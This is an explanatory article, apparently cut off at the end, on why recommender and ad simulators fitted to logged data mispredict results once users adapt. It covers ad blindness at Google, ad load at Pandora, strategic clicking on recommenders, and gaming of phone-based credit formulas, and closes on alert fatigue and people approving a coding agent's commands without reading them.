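# When users adapt to a deployed policy: why simulators trained on logged data mislead

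## What is a simulator trained on logged data, and why use one?

A simulator trained on logged data is a computer model of how people respond to a system, built from records of how they responded in the past. Companies use such models to test changes before real users see them. Suppose a website shows two ads on each page and earns 20 ad clicks per 1,000 pages. Its engineers fit a simulator to a year of click records, test several hundred settings in it, and find that four ads a page should bring 32 clicks per 1,000 pages. When they launch the new setting, clicks are close to the forecast in the first week, but three months later they have fallen to 24 because users have learned where the ads are and no longer look there. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls this habit ads blindness. The simulator could not have predicted this fall, because every click in its records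 came from people accustomed to two ads a page.

### Policies, states and rewards

The ad server, the program that decides which ads go on a page, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A crude policy might show two ads on every page. A finer one might show three ads to someone who is shopping and none to someone who has just arrived.

Engineers usually write such problems down as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions taken one after another when the outcomes are uncertain. It has five parts. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *DEAR*, define each of them for a system that places ads among the recommended clips on Douyin, a Chinese short-video site:

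- The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Zhao and colleagues use the videos and ads the user has already watched, the list of videos about to appear, and details such as the phone's operating system. Strictly, the state also includes things nobody records, such as how far the user still trusts the ads.
- The action is what the system does in that state: whether to insert an ad, which ad, and where in the list.
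- The reward is a number that scores the immediate result. In *DEAR* it is the income from the ad plus a term that depends on whether the user goes on to the next list or leaves.
- The transition probability is the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count today.

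The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward now and *r*₁ is the reward one step later. As Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, only the immediate reward matters if γ is 0. Zhao and colleagues set γ at 0.95, so a reward fourteen lists ahead still counts about half as much as an immediate one (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). But they score a policy by the rewards it accumulates within one session, and an average session on the site lasted about 18 minutes. If a user takes three months to stop looking at ads, the change happens over many sessions, so the sum leaves out most of the lost reward.

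"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is harmless if the state includes everything relevant, but less reliable when the state is limited to what the database contains. Two users with identical viewing histories may differ a good deal in their patience with advertising, and a model given only those histories must make the same predictions for both.

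The state distribution of a policy is how often each state occurs while that policy runs. On the website, a visitor who reads ten pages sees 20 ads under the old policy of two ads a page and 40 under the new policy of four. The state "has already seen 40 ads today" is therefore rare under the old policy and common under the new one.

### Fitting a simulator to logs

Logged data are records of situations, actions and responses collected while an earlier policy, called the logging policy, was running. The usual formulation, as Chen and colleagues note, treats the system as the agent and the user as its environment, so simulating the environment means simulating people.

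Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RLTP*, built a simulator this way at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, to work on pacing ads. An advertiser buys a certain number of ad displays for the day, and every five minutes the system sets the share of incoming requests it will try to fill, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 2. The state covers the number of ads displayed so far, the click rate so far, the time, and summaries of the users and ads. Wei and colleagues took one week of logs, with 8.85 million requests and 1.12 million displayed ads, and rearranged them into rows of state, action, reward and next state. They then trained a neural network to predict the number of displays and clicks in the next state from the current state and action, minimising the average squared difference between prediction and record.

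After that, the network takes the place of the users. The policy under training picks an action, and the network returns a predicted reward and a predicted next state. This repeats for 288 steps, which make up one simulated day. The training procedure then adjusts the policy slightly to increase the predicted reward and starts another day.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, has used a different kind of simulator, described in *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018). It replays old searches through the real auction software with altered settings, and the software lays out the page as it would have looked. A model then has to predict the clicks, since no user saw that page. The replay reproduced more than 99 per cent of usable logged requests correctly, so the software part is close to exact and most of the uncertainty is about how users would behave. The simulator in *Towards Fairness in Personalized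 Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also re-runs the ad ranking and auction on production logs.

### Why firms do not simply test on users

The obvious alternative to a simulator is an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, calls such experiments the gold standard but notes that in practice a firm can run only a few at once, each may be expensive, and the result may not carry over to other conditions. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) adds the risk that a bad version will harm the users who are given it.

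These objections become decisive when a policy learns by trial and error, because it has to make mistakes to learn. Wei and colleagues trained their pacing policy for 30,000 simulated days, which would take about 82 years on a single live campaign. Early in training, the policy delivered more than three times as many displays as the advertiser had ordered. On the live platform, serious over-delivery means paying advertisers back. Wei and colleagues considered live training from a random start almost impossible because it would annoy users and waste advertisers' budgets.

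Another reason to use a simulator is speed. Bing's advertising staff ran more than 10,000 simulation jobs a year, according to Bayir and colleagues, far more than they could have tested on users. A simulator also allows experiments that can't be run live. Bayir and colleagues give the example of advertisers' bids, which the company may be legally unable to change but can change freely in a replay. Bernardi and colleagues give the examples of users' preferences and market conditions.

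These are reasonable grounds for simulating, since a firm that refused would either test very little or test on its customers. But the firm still has to judge how far to trust the simulated results. Zhao and colleagues report that their ad policy earned a reward of 10.96, 20 per cent more than the 9.12 earned by the policy then in use on Douyin. Both figures come from a simulated environment, and they report no live test.

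### Why simulated and live results differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's results in the simulator and its results in use. It has three sources: the simulator fits the logged data imperfectly, the new policy leads to states that are rare in the logs, and people react to the new policy.

Imperfect fit is the most familiar source of error. Predicted clicks differ from actual clicks even in situations that the logs cover thoroughly. These errors may average out for a policy chosen without the simulator, but they tend not to for a policy trained inside it, because training favours whatever scores well, even when the score is a mistake. If the simulator overestimates how often people click on ads late at night, the trained policy will show too many ads then. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robots, where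 a controller can do very well in simulation merely by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies.

The model has to extrapolate in states that are rare in the logs, and a new policy can spend much of its time in those states. This lack of coverage is easy to underestimate when a database has millions of rows. Stavinova and colleagues point out that each user has responded to only a small fraction of the available items, and that the earlier system influenced which ones, so popular items are overrepresented. Bayir and colleagues concede that their replay is difficult to use for settings far from those in live traffic, because its click model then receives inputs unlike its training data. The simulator is therefore least reliable for large changes, where a forecast would be most useful.

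Users' reaction to the new policy is a different kind of problem, discussed below. The forecast can fail even if the model fits the logs perfectly and the logs cover every kind of page, because the new policy changes how people behave. The same visitor may click less than before on the same page. Bayir and colleagues' replay at Bing explicitly assumes no such change. It holds the users' queries and the advertisers' data at their logged values and recomputes only the clicks. An advertiser who would bid less under the new auction settings therefore keeps bidding the old amount in the simulator.

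More data of the same kind will improve an imperfect fit, and deliberately varying the logging policy, for example by showing four ads on a random one page in a hundred, will add data on rare states. But neither will show how people behave after three months of seeing four ads on every page.

### Shifts from outside and shifts from the policy

Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. For example, people shop more before the winter holidays. Wei and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which the publishers whose apps display the ads often load an ad in advance and show it later. The publishers change the length of this delay to suit their own traffic and marketing goals, and the ad platform cannot know about these changes at the time.

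Statisticians call such a change covariate shift when the mix of situations changes but the response to each situation stays the same, as when more visitors come by phone but phone users click as they did before. They call it concept drift when the response to a given situation changes, so a model that used to predict that response correctly becomes wrong. Both terms apply whatever the cause, and a holiday season or a new ad policy can produce either one.

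Whether the users' reaction counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on what the logs record. If the logs recorded each user's trust in ads, a loss of trust would appear as more users in low-trust states, which is covariate shift. Because the logs don't record trust, the same loss appears as concept drift, since users with the same records now click less often.

When deciding whether to launch, the cause of a change matters more than its label. A quiet January would have happened under the old policy too. It lowers the earnings of both versions, so the forecast of absolute earnings is wrong, but the comparison between them may well still hold. Ads blindness caused by showing four ads a page lowers the earnings of only the four-ad version, so it can turn a predicted gain into a loss. On the website above, a further drop from 24 clicks to below 20 would be enough.

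### The comparison with robotics

The phrase "sim-to-real" comes from robotics, where engineers train a controller in a physics simulator and then transfer it to a machine. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that people often conflate. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two environments, |*J*sim(π) − *J*real(π)|, where *J* is the expected discounted total of rewards and π is the policy. The performance gap is the sim-to-real gap defined above for ad servers. A robust controller can work well on a real robot even if its simulator's physics were somewhat wrong, so a reality gap need not produce a large performance gap.

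Roboticists mostly contend with simulators that match the real world imperfectly. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which deals with robot hands that grip objects with a controlled force, lists four discrepancies: cameras are noisy where the simulator supplies exact positions, motors have slack and delays, the simulated physics of contact is too simple, and the robot encounters observations that were not in its training. Friction, which is part of the contact physics, is hard to model because it varies with the speed at which surfaces slide past each other and because simulators use cruder formulas to save computing time. But deploying a robot does not change friction, so an engineer who measures the grip of a rubber fingertip on glass can reuse the value for later controllers. A click rate measured under one ad policy may not hold under the next.

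The contrast is not absolute. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear among the effects that simulators usually omit. Joints loosen and materials weaken with repeated use, so a controller that drives a machine hard will eventually change how the machine behaves. They also note that simulators typically represent people who work near robots as simple agents with preset movements and a few basic responses. A policy trained with these agents may come to rely on behaviour that real people do not show.

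## What happened when users learned to ignore ads?

Web designers call people's habit of looking past anything on a page that resembles an advertisement "banner blindness". The classic measurement of how this habit grows comes from Google's search ads. In a 2015 paper, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked together at Google, defined ads blindness as a fall in people's inherent propensity to click on ads or otherwise interact with them, and ads sightedness as a rise in it. Because the definitions concern behaviour, ads blindness covers both people who no longer notice the ads and people who notice them but have decided they are rarely worth a click.

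The study describes Google's ads as they were about a decade ago, and its figures are no guide to the company's ads today. Its lasting contribution is a way to separate what a change does at once from what users learn over the following months. On the website described earlier, the first-week rise from 20 to 32 clicks per 1,000 pages is the direct effect, and the later fall to 24 is the learned effect. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write the sum as

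long-term effect = τ + lim δ(*t*) as *t* → ∞,

where τ is the effect on the first day of exposure and δ(*t*) is what users have learned by day *t*. For the website, that is 12 − 8 = 4 extra clicks per 1,000 pages.

### Why a longer A/B test is not enough

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a summary of their work, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why running an A/B test for three months and tracking the difference between the groups fails to measure what users have learned. Google can keep a browser in the same group throughout such a test because it usually forms groups by cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on later visits. But the learned effect is often much smaller than the direct effect, and the direct effect drifts with the season and with other updates to the system.

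Suppose a new ranking rule raises clicks by 10 per cent in March but only 5 per cent in June. Ad blindness might explain the whole five-point fall. Or it might explain only two points, with the other three arising because the rule suited March's ads better than June's. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same two numbers.

Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this drift with a statistical model. Many factors could change the direct effect, most of them don't interact with the treatment, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Any such model's estimate of a small learned effect would have depended heavily on its assumptions, and they doubted it would be credible enough to support an important business decision.

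### Giving both groups the same ads

Hohnhold and colleagues added a stage to the experiment that they call the post-period. After the A/B test had run its full length, they gave both groups identical ads under the same rules and kept every cookie in its original group. Engineers call a comparison of identical treatments an A/A test, and they normally use it to look for faults in the randomisation. In the post-period, the two groups get the same treatment, so any difference in their clicks must come from what they saw before. The researchers also ran an A/A test before the treatment started, to check that the groups began alike.

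On the website, half the visitors would see two ads a page for three months while the other half saw four. Then everyone would see two. If the first group now clicked on ads 20 times per 1,000 pages and the second 15 times, three months of seeing more ads would have reduced the second group's willingness to click by a quarter. A public holiday during the measurement would barely affect the comparison, because both groups would be seeing the same pages that day.

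The drawback is that there is no result until the treatment ends, which can take several months. Users may also start to readjust as soon as the old ads return, so measuring over a long post-period could understate what they had learned.

### Watching the habit form

To follow the change while it was happening, Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the first. With A for the old treatment and B for the new one, the procedure is as follows:

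1. A fixed group of cookies gets B every day.
2. A large pool of other cookies gets A.
3. Each day, the system draws a new random sample from the pool, gives it B for that day only, and then returns it to A.
4. The researchers compare that day's sample with the fixed group.

Both groups see B on the same day, so the season and the state of the ad system are the same for both. But the fixed group has seen B since the start, while a cookie drawn from the pool that day has almost always seen A until then. Hohnhold and colleagues call this the cookie cookie-day comparison, because one experiment assigns cookies once and the other reassigns them daily.

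| Comparison | Treatment group on the day of measurement | Comparison group on that day | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long A/B test | Sees B after months of B | Sees A after months of A | Direct and learned effects |
| Post-period | Sees A after months of B | Sees A after months of A | Learned effect |
| Cookie cookie-day | Sees B after months of B | Sees B after months of A | Learned effect so far |

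In symbols, if *T*(*s*, *t*) is the average number of clicks on day *t* among users who first received B on day *s*, the estimate is

δ(*t*) = *T*(0, *t*) − *T*(*t*, *t*).

Simionato and colleagues at Huawei object that this wastes data, because it uses only the first day from each set of newcomers. If newcomers stay on B, those who joined on day 3 can also serve as the experienced group in a comparison with those who joined on day 10, which gives a second estimate of seven days' learning. Simionato and colleagues average all such estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulated experiments, this halved the average width of the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.76 to 0.38. The average error in their estimates of the final long-term effect fell less, from 0.15 to 0.13.

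### What users learned, and how fast

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learning for ten changes to Google's ad system, which altered either the ad load (how many ads appear) or the ranking algorithm. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out. Exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the ten changes reasonably well. Since nobody has learned anything at the start, such a curve has the form

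δ(*t*) = δ∞(1 − e^(−β*t*)),

where δ∞ is the final learned effect and β is the learning rate. The final effect differed from one change to another, in direction as well as size, while β was roughly the same for all of them. If users were halfway to the new level after four weeks, for example, they would be three-quarters of the way after eight weeks and seven-eighths after twelve, whether they were learning to ignore ads or to trust them.

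Whether users became more or less likely to click ads depended mainly on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. Hohnhold and O'Brien measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. The number of ads matters partly because an auction that works well fills the first places with the best ads available, so each extra place tends to go to a weaker one. People who click on several poor ads come to expect little from the next one, even if it is good.

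To see what this does to income, it helps to break revenue into its parts. The essayist Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes the equation from the 2015 paper:

revenue = users × (tasks ÷ users) × (queries ÷ tasks) × (ads ÷ queries) × (clicks ÷ ads) × (cost ÷ clicks).

A task is something the user wants to get done, and it may take several queries. If each page on the example website counts as one query, doubling the ads doubles the fourth term, ads per query. Clicks per 1,000 ads drop immediately from 10 to 8, because the added ads attract fewer clicks, and then from 8 to 6 as visitors learn to ignore ads. If nothing else changes, revenue is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.2, a gain of 20 per cent rather than the 60 per cent suggested by the first week's figures. If learning had reduced clicks per ad by 37.5 per cent, from 8 to 5 per 1,000, there would have been no gain.

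In Google's experiments, learning had no statistically significant effect on the number of users or on tasks per user. The researchers suspected this was because of the company's attention to quality, and noted that experiments on other sites had indicated that learning can change how much people use a site. Use can also rise because a site has become worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, which looks like success, but later more of them abandon it.

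### Predicting the habit from a short test

A three-month study of every proposed change would have badly slowed development, so Hohnhold and colleagues built models that predict the learned effect from measurements available in a short test, chiefly those of ad quality. They used the predictions to define the score by which Google's engineers judged ad experiments. This let an ordinary test account for ad blindness that had not yet developed.

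They had what they called "extremely small data" for training these models, despite the company's enormous number of searches, because each data point was a complete long-term study, usually with about three months of treatment. They warn in particular about cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Several of their studies had tried similar changes. If one of these is in the fitting data and a similar one is in the test data, the model will look more accurate than it will be on a new kind of change. They kept the models simple enough to interpret, partly to reduce this danger.

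The models worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ad system. Changes to the interface, such as how ads look on the page, were much harder to model, and Hohnhold and colleagues left them out. According to undated internal Google slides, which the US Department of Justice (2023) published as an exhibit in its antitrust case against the company, Google can predict blindness, but only for small variations in the short-term measurements.

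### What Google changed

In 2011 Google altered the ranking function in its ad auction to account for the long-term impact of showing each ad, with more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. The slides show a score of this kind:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − β.

Here β is a penalty for ad blindness and is unrelated to the learning rate above. Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 per click and 3 per cent of users are likely to click, so showing the ad should earn 6 cents. Another bids $1.10 with a click rate of 5 per cent, so its ad should earn 5.5 cents. An auction that ranks ads only by immediate income puts the first ad ahead. If the first ad is poor enough to receive a 1-cent penalty and the second, better ad receives a 0.2-cent penalty, their scores become 5.0 and 5.3 cents, and the second ad ranks first.

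The larger change was on phones, where Hohnhold and colleagues saw strong learned effects. Google reduced the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years, in a series of launches, and used one of them to measure learning. It extended that launch to a further 10 per cent of traffic each week for ten weeks, and compared each group with a holdout of users who stayed on the old version. Every group's click rate per ad jumped on its first day, because the remaining ads were better, and then kept rising. On any given date the earlier groups had lived with the change for longer, so the differences between groups showed how much users had learned. By Gwern's reading of the graph, the longest-exposed group reached a click rate more than 18 per cent above the holdout's. That figure includes the first-day jump, so the learned part was smaller.

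Hohnhold and colleagues estimated that the long-term change in revenue would be positive. Gwern points out that an 18 per cent rise in clicks per ad can't make up for halving the number of ads, since 0.5 × 1.18 is 0.59. He infers that mobile users must have searched 50 to 70 per cent more. This is a weak guess, because the 18 per cent comes from a single launch, while the 50 per cent is the total for the whole series of launches. His calculation also assumes that the price of a click stayed the same.

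The Justice Department's exhibit also describes a set of auction changes that Google's staff named Melting Pot. The changes cut the ad load drastically by raising the reserves, the minimum scores an ad needs to appear. Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply at first but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. Anyone judging Melting Pot by a two-week test would probably have cancelled it. The staff also noted that people appeared to search about 0.4 per cent more, which suggests that the learned effect on usage was small but perhaps not zero.

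Sightedness may not explain the whole recovery, because higher reserves also raise the price advertisers pay. Google's staff described the reserves' two functions, setting prices and protecting users, as inseparable. An immediate price rise can't explain a recovery that took weeks, but advertisers might have contributed to it by adjusting their bids during that time.

### How far to trust the measurements

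The experiments track cookies, not people, so someone who deletes cookies, or searches on both a laptop and a phone, may see both the new ads and the old ones. This makes the groups' histories more alike, which tends to make the learned effect look smaller than it is. Cookies that survive for three months may also belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the learned effects, and that there is no obvious reason why quality should predict a bias in cookies. They also found that larger changes produced larger effects, and that comparisons which should show no effect showed none. These checks make it hard to dismiss the effect as an artefact, but they are weaker evidence of its exact size.

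All the learning measurements are averages over large groups. A 2 per cent fall in clicks could mean that everybody clicks slightly less, or that one user in fifty has stopped clicking. The two cases call for different policies. In the second, a company could keep its ads for most people and spare the few who are tired of them.

The experiments randomise users, but each advertiser deals with both the treatment and control groups and sets its bids by the combined result. A test on a small share of cookies therefore also won't capture how advertisers would respond if a change applied to everyone, such as by bidding less or writing better ads.

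Users who leave for good can be hard to account for because they drop out of the average. Simionato and colleagues illustrate this with a streaming service that inserts an ad between streams. They took 14 days of click records from 41,768 users, added an artificial rise in clicks that faded with time, and made some of the treated users leave. The average estimates were +0.32 for the short-term effect and +0.02 for the long-term effect on remaining users, so the ads looked harmless. When the calculation included the clicks lost with the departed users, the estimated change in lifetime value was −0.70. Simionato and colleagues chose the rate of departure, so the result shows that the standard calculation can miss such a loss, but not how often such losses occur.

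Everyone who measured Google's ads worked for Google, and outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. Gwern wrote to the researchers several times for more details and got no reply. Google also has an interest in publishing evidence that its profit and its users' satisfaction go together. But it acted on the finding by removing ads that were earning money, and staff described the same pattern in confidential slides. This is good evidence that Google believed its results, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

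### What a simulator fitted to one period would miss

The example website's simulator was fitted to clicks from the two-ad period, so at best it can predict how the freshly drawn group in a cookie cookie-day comparison would behave. It therefore estimates the direct effect, τ, and leaves out δ, the part that the comparison was designed to measure.

Adding logs from a short live test helps less than one might expect. If users take four weeks to get halfway to their new level, the logs of a two-week test contain, on average, only about 15 per cent of the final learned effect. A model fitted to those logs would treat this early behaviour as the users' final behaviour.

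A simulator that doesn't model user learning consistently overrates policies that show more or worse ads, because it omits the ad blindness they cause, and underrates policies that show fewer and better ones. An optimiser that searches thousands of settings in such a simulator will tend to choose settings that show too many ads.

According to the slides, Google's staff still used simulation to search the space of possible auctions offline. They ran long-term blindness experiments to check that revenue per thousand searches was higher in the long run, and special experiments to fill gaps in the logs, for instance on ads that had never appeared in the top position. But their predictions of blindness held for small variations, and a search through simulated auctions can easily produce a large one.

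More recent Google research, described in PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift from CPC to user lifetime*, includes users' habit of ignoring ads in the model. Each user's state is a personal click rate, and the ads shown in one round change that rate for the next. To fit such a model, researchers still need to know how much a given set of ads changes the rate, and logs collected under an unchanged ad policy contain little evidence of that.

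## How else do people change their behaviour when a system is deployed?

Besides learning to ignore ads, people may react to a deployed policy by using a service less or leaving it, steering an algorithm towards what they want, gaming a rule that hands out money, or no longer checking a system they have come to trust. These reactions differ greatly in speed and size, and a few benefit the firm that deployed the policy.

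### Using the service less, or leaving it

Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays audio ads between songs. From June 2014 to April 2016, it ran an experiment on almost 35 million listeners (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Nine randomly chosen groups heard different numbers of ads, while a control group heard Pandora's usual schedule of ads. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout the experiment.

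The groups had 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour, averaging 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each, so the planned load ran from 3 to 12 ads an hour. Listeners actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average, compared with 3.6 in the control group. Pandora often had no suitable ad for a slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80 per cent of listening.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9 per cent less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8 per cent more. Across all the groups the relationship was close to linear, with each extra ad per hour reducing listening by 2.08 per cent, give or take 0.23. How ads were grouped into breaks made little difference, although listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long ones.

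Most of the loss came from people returning less often. About 40 per cent came from listeners who were no longer active, and 42 per cent from active listeners who tuned in on fewer days. The other 18 per cent came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. Goli and colleagues suggest that external factors, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long a session lasts. A score that counts only the rewards within one session, like the one for Douyin's ad policy, would miss most of a loss like this.

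The reaction was also slow. In the first month, a 1 per cent rise in the number of ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02 per cent. By the end the reduction was 0.07 per cent, and it had levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the reaction by a factor of three. Even three months, the usual length of Google's studies of ads blindness, would have been too short.

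Different reactions to the same policy can also happen at different speeds. Pandora sold an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month, and hearing more ads led some listeners to buy it. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, and the younger group was more likely to leave.

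*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later experiment on more than seven million users. The effect of ad load on subscriptions levelled off in under six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore have captured nearly all the new subscriptions but only part of the lost listening, making a heavy ad load look better than it was.

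The reaction at Pandora was still small compared with the change that caused it. One more ad per hour is an increase of 28 per cent over the control group's load. If listening falls by 2 per cent, the total number of ads played still rises by about a quarter. The researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from discussing whether that would have been profitable. They acknowledge that the true reaction may be somewhat larger than they measured, because some listeners could have moved to the website, where the ads hadn't changed, but they think this effect was probably small.

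Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned all this without an experiment. Ad loads already varied among the 18 million people in the control group, because advertisers wanted to reach some ages and cities more than others. The researchers used several standard statistical methods to estimate the effect of ads from this variation alone:

| Method | Change in listening hours per extra ad per hour |
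|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple regression on the control group | −3.5% |
| Regression with controls for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group in each city | −11.5% |

The more elaborate methods did worse. Goli and colleagues suspect this is partly because advertisers limit how often one person may hear the same ad. Someone who listens all day reaches these limits and then hears fewer ads per hour. The logs therefore include many people who listen for a long time and hear few ads per hour, and an analyst could easily conclude that hearing fewer ads makes people listen longer. For subscriptions, the estimate from the logged data even had the wrong sign, suggesting that more ads would lead fewer people to subscribe.

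A simulator built on these estimates would have exaggerated listeners' reaction, whereas the example website's simulator left out users' reaction. So an engineer who knows only that a simulator was trained on logs can't tell which way to correct its forecast.

### Steering the algorithm

Many people know that a recommendation system learns from what they click, and some choose their clicks to influence it. A listener may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want many more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results.

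Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever the participant did, so the groups could differ only in what they believed about the algorithm. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information.

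Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered, or about 1.8 times as many (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The listening-time group also used the buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than the group given no information, although its instructions didn't mention the buttons. Participants seem to have arrived believing that likes matter, and to have acted on that belief unless told otherwise.

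Promising participants recommendations also changed their behaviour. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, made 3.0 more skips in the first five seconds of a song, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information about their tastes.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't simply doing what the instructions hinted at, because the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour that no instruction had mentioned, such as clicks on the pause and back buttons. This is good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but the motive is less certain. If participants pressed "like" to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did.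 They call this surprising, and suggest that participants assumed from experience that likes were the best way to influence an algorithm.

About 47 per cent of participants reported behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because the question gave two examples of such behaviour, and the researchers had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. It classed 28 per cent as not strategic and 25 per cent as unclear. Some answers are quite specific, though. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others keep several YouTube accounts, or browse privately when they don't want a search to affect their recommendations.

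If people behave this way, the same tastes will produce different logs under different algorithms. Suppose a music service announces that it will learn from listening time instead of likes. If its users react as Cen and colleagues' participants did, likes could fall by almost half without any change in what people enjoy. In a simulator fitted to the old logs, fewer likes would mean worse songs. The opposite mistake is possible too. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may attract more likes because its choices are poor and users are working harder to correct it. Because people respond to what they believe about the algorithm, rewording a help page could also change the logs, even if the policy stayed the same.

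### Gaming a rule for money

Music listeners usually want an algorithm to judge their taste correctly, but loan applicants may want it to overestimate how likely they are to repay. In Kenya, lenders offer "digital credit" through phone apps that use records of calls, texts and other activity to predict who will repay. Borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied this gaming by giving their own app to 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

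The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks the app offered a small reward for one kind of action, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. For every US cent offered per action, participants sent about 25 more texts a week, but they called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Texting is easier to increase because texts are cheap and don't require anyone else to cooperate.

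Björkegren and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let *x*₀ be how often someone would naturally do something, *x* how often they do it once a rule pays them for it, β the payment per action, and *c* a measure of how costly the habit is to change. If the person weighs the payment β*x* against an effort of ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², the best choice is

*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*.

People therefore change a habit more when the rule rewards it heavily and when it is easy to change. The rule is trained on *x*₀ but applied to *x*, so a habit that predicts income very well in the logs may be a poor basis for payments if people can easily change it.

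Next, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a payment calculator. The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants who couldn't see it tended, if anything, to send more texts, which lowered their score. Those who could see it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, but these estimates are too noisy to show how large the change was.

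The loss of accuracy was clearer. For income, intelligence and phone activity together, the standard formulas had a typical error of $4.00 when participants couldn't see them and $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23 per cent. The researchers also tested formulas that adjusted for gaming by putting less weight on habits that are easy to change. In the income formula, the penalty for each text fell from 0.40 to 0.11 cents. When participants could see the adjusted formulas, the error was $4.31, about 8 per cent higher than with the hidden standard formulas.

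These percentages demonstrate the mechanism, but they might not carry over to real lending. The formulas were weak because phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. Each comparison also rests on a few hundred weekly results. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) is a later revision. Real borrowers may also become better at gaming the formulas, because they have years to experiment and can copy one another. The researchers tried to allow for this by discussing ways to change each habit with participants at enrolment.

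The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. A formula that people can game will therefore shift money towards those who are good at gaming it, whether or not they have the characteristic it is meant to reward.

Governments have met the same problem on a larger scale. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme, and the resulting manipulation was worth about 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget (Camacho and Conover, cited by Björkegren and colleagues). Spammers and fraudsters also change their messages or applications until a filter lets them through.

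### Checking less

Just as users develop ads blindness, people can become inattentive to anything that repeatedly calls for their attention. For example, a doctor who has seen dozens of unimportant drug-interaction warnings from hospital software may dismiss the next one unread, a habit known as alert fatigue. Even if each warning is sensible on its own, adding more can make all of them less effective. A simulator built on the assumption that doctors read every warning with the same care would predict that more warnings are always safer.

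Attention can also decline because a system works well. An AI coding agent, which writes and runs code for its user, may ask for approval before it runs a command. A cautious beginner might read every request at first, then approve most of them automatically after a few months without trouble.

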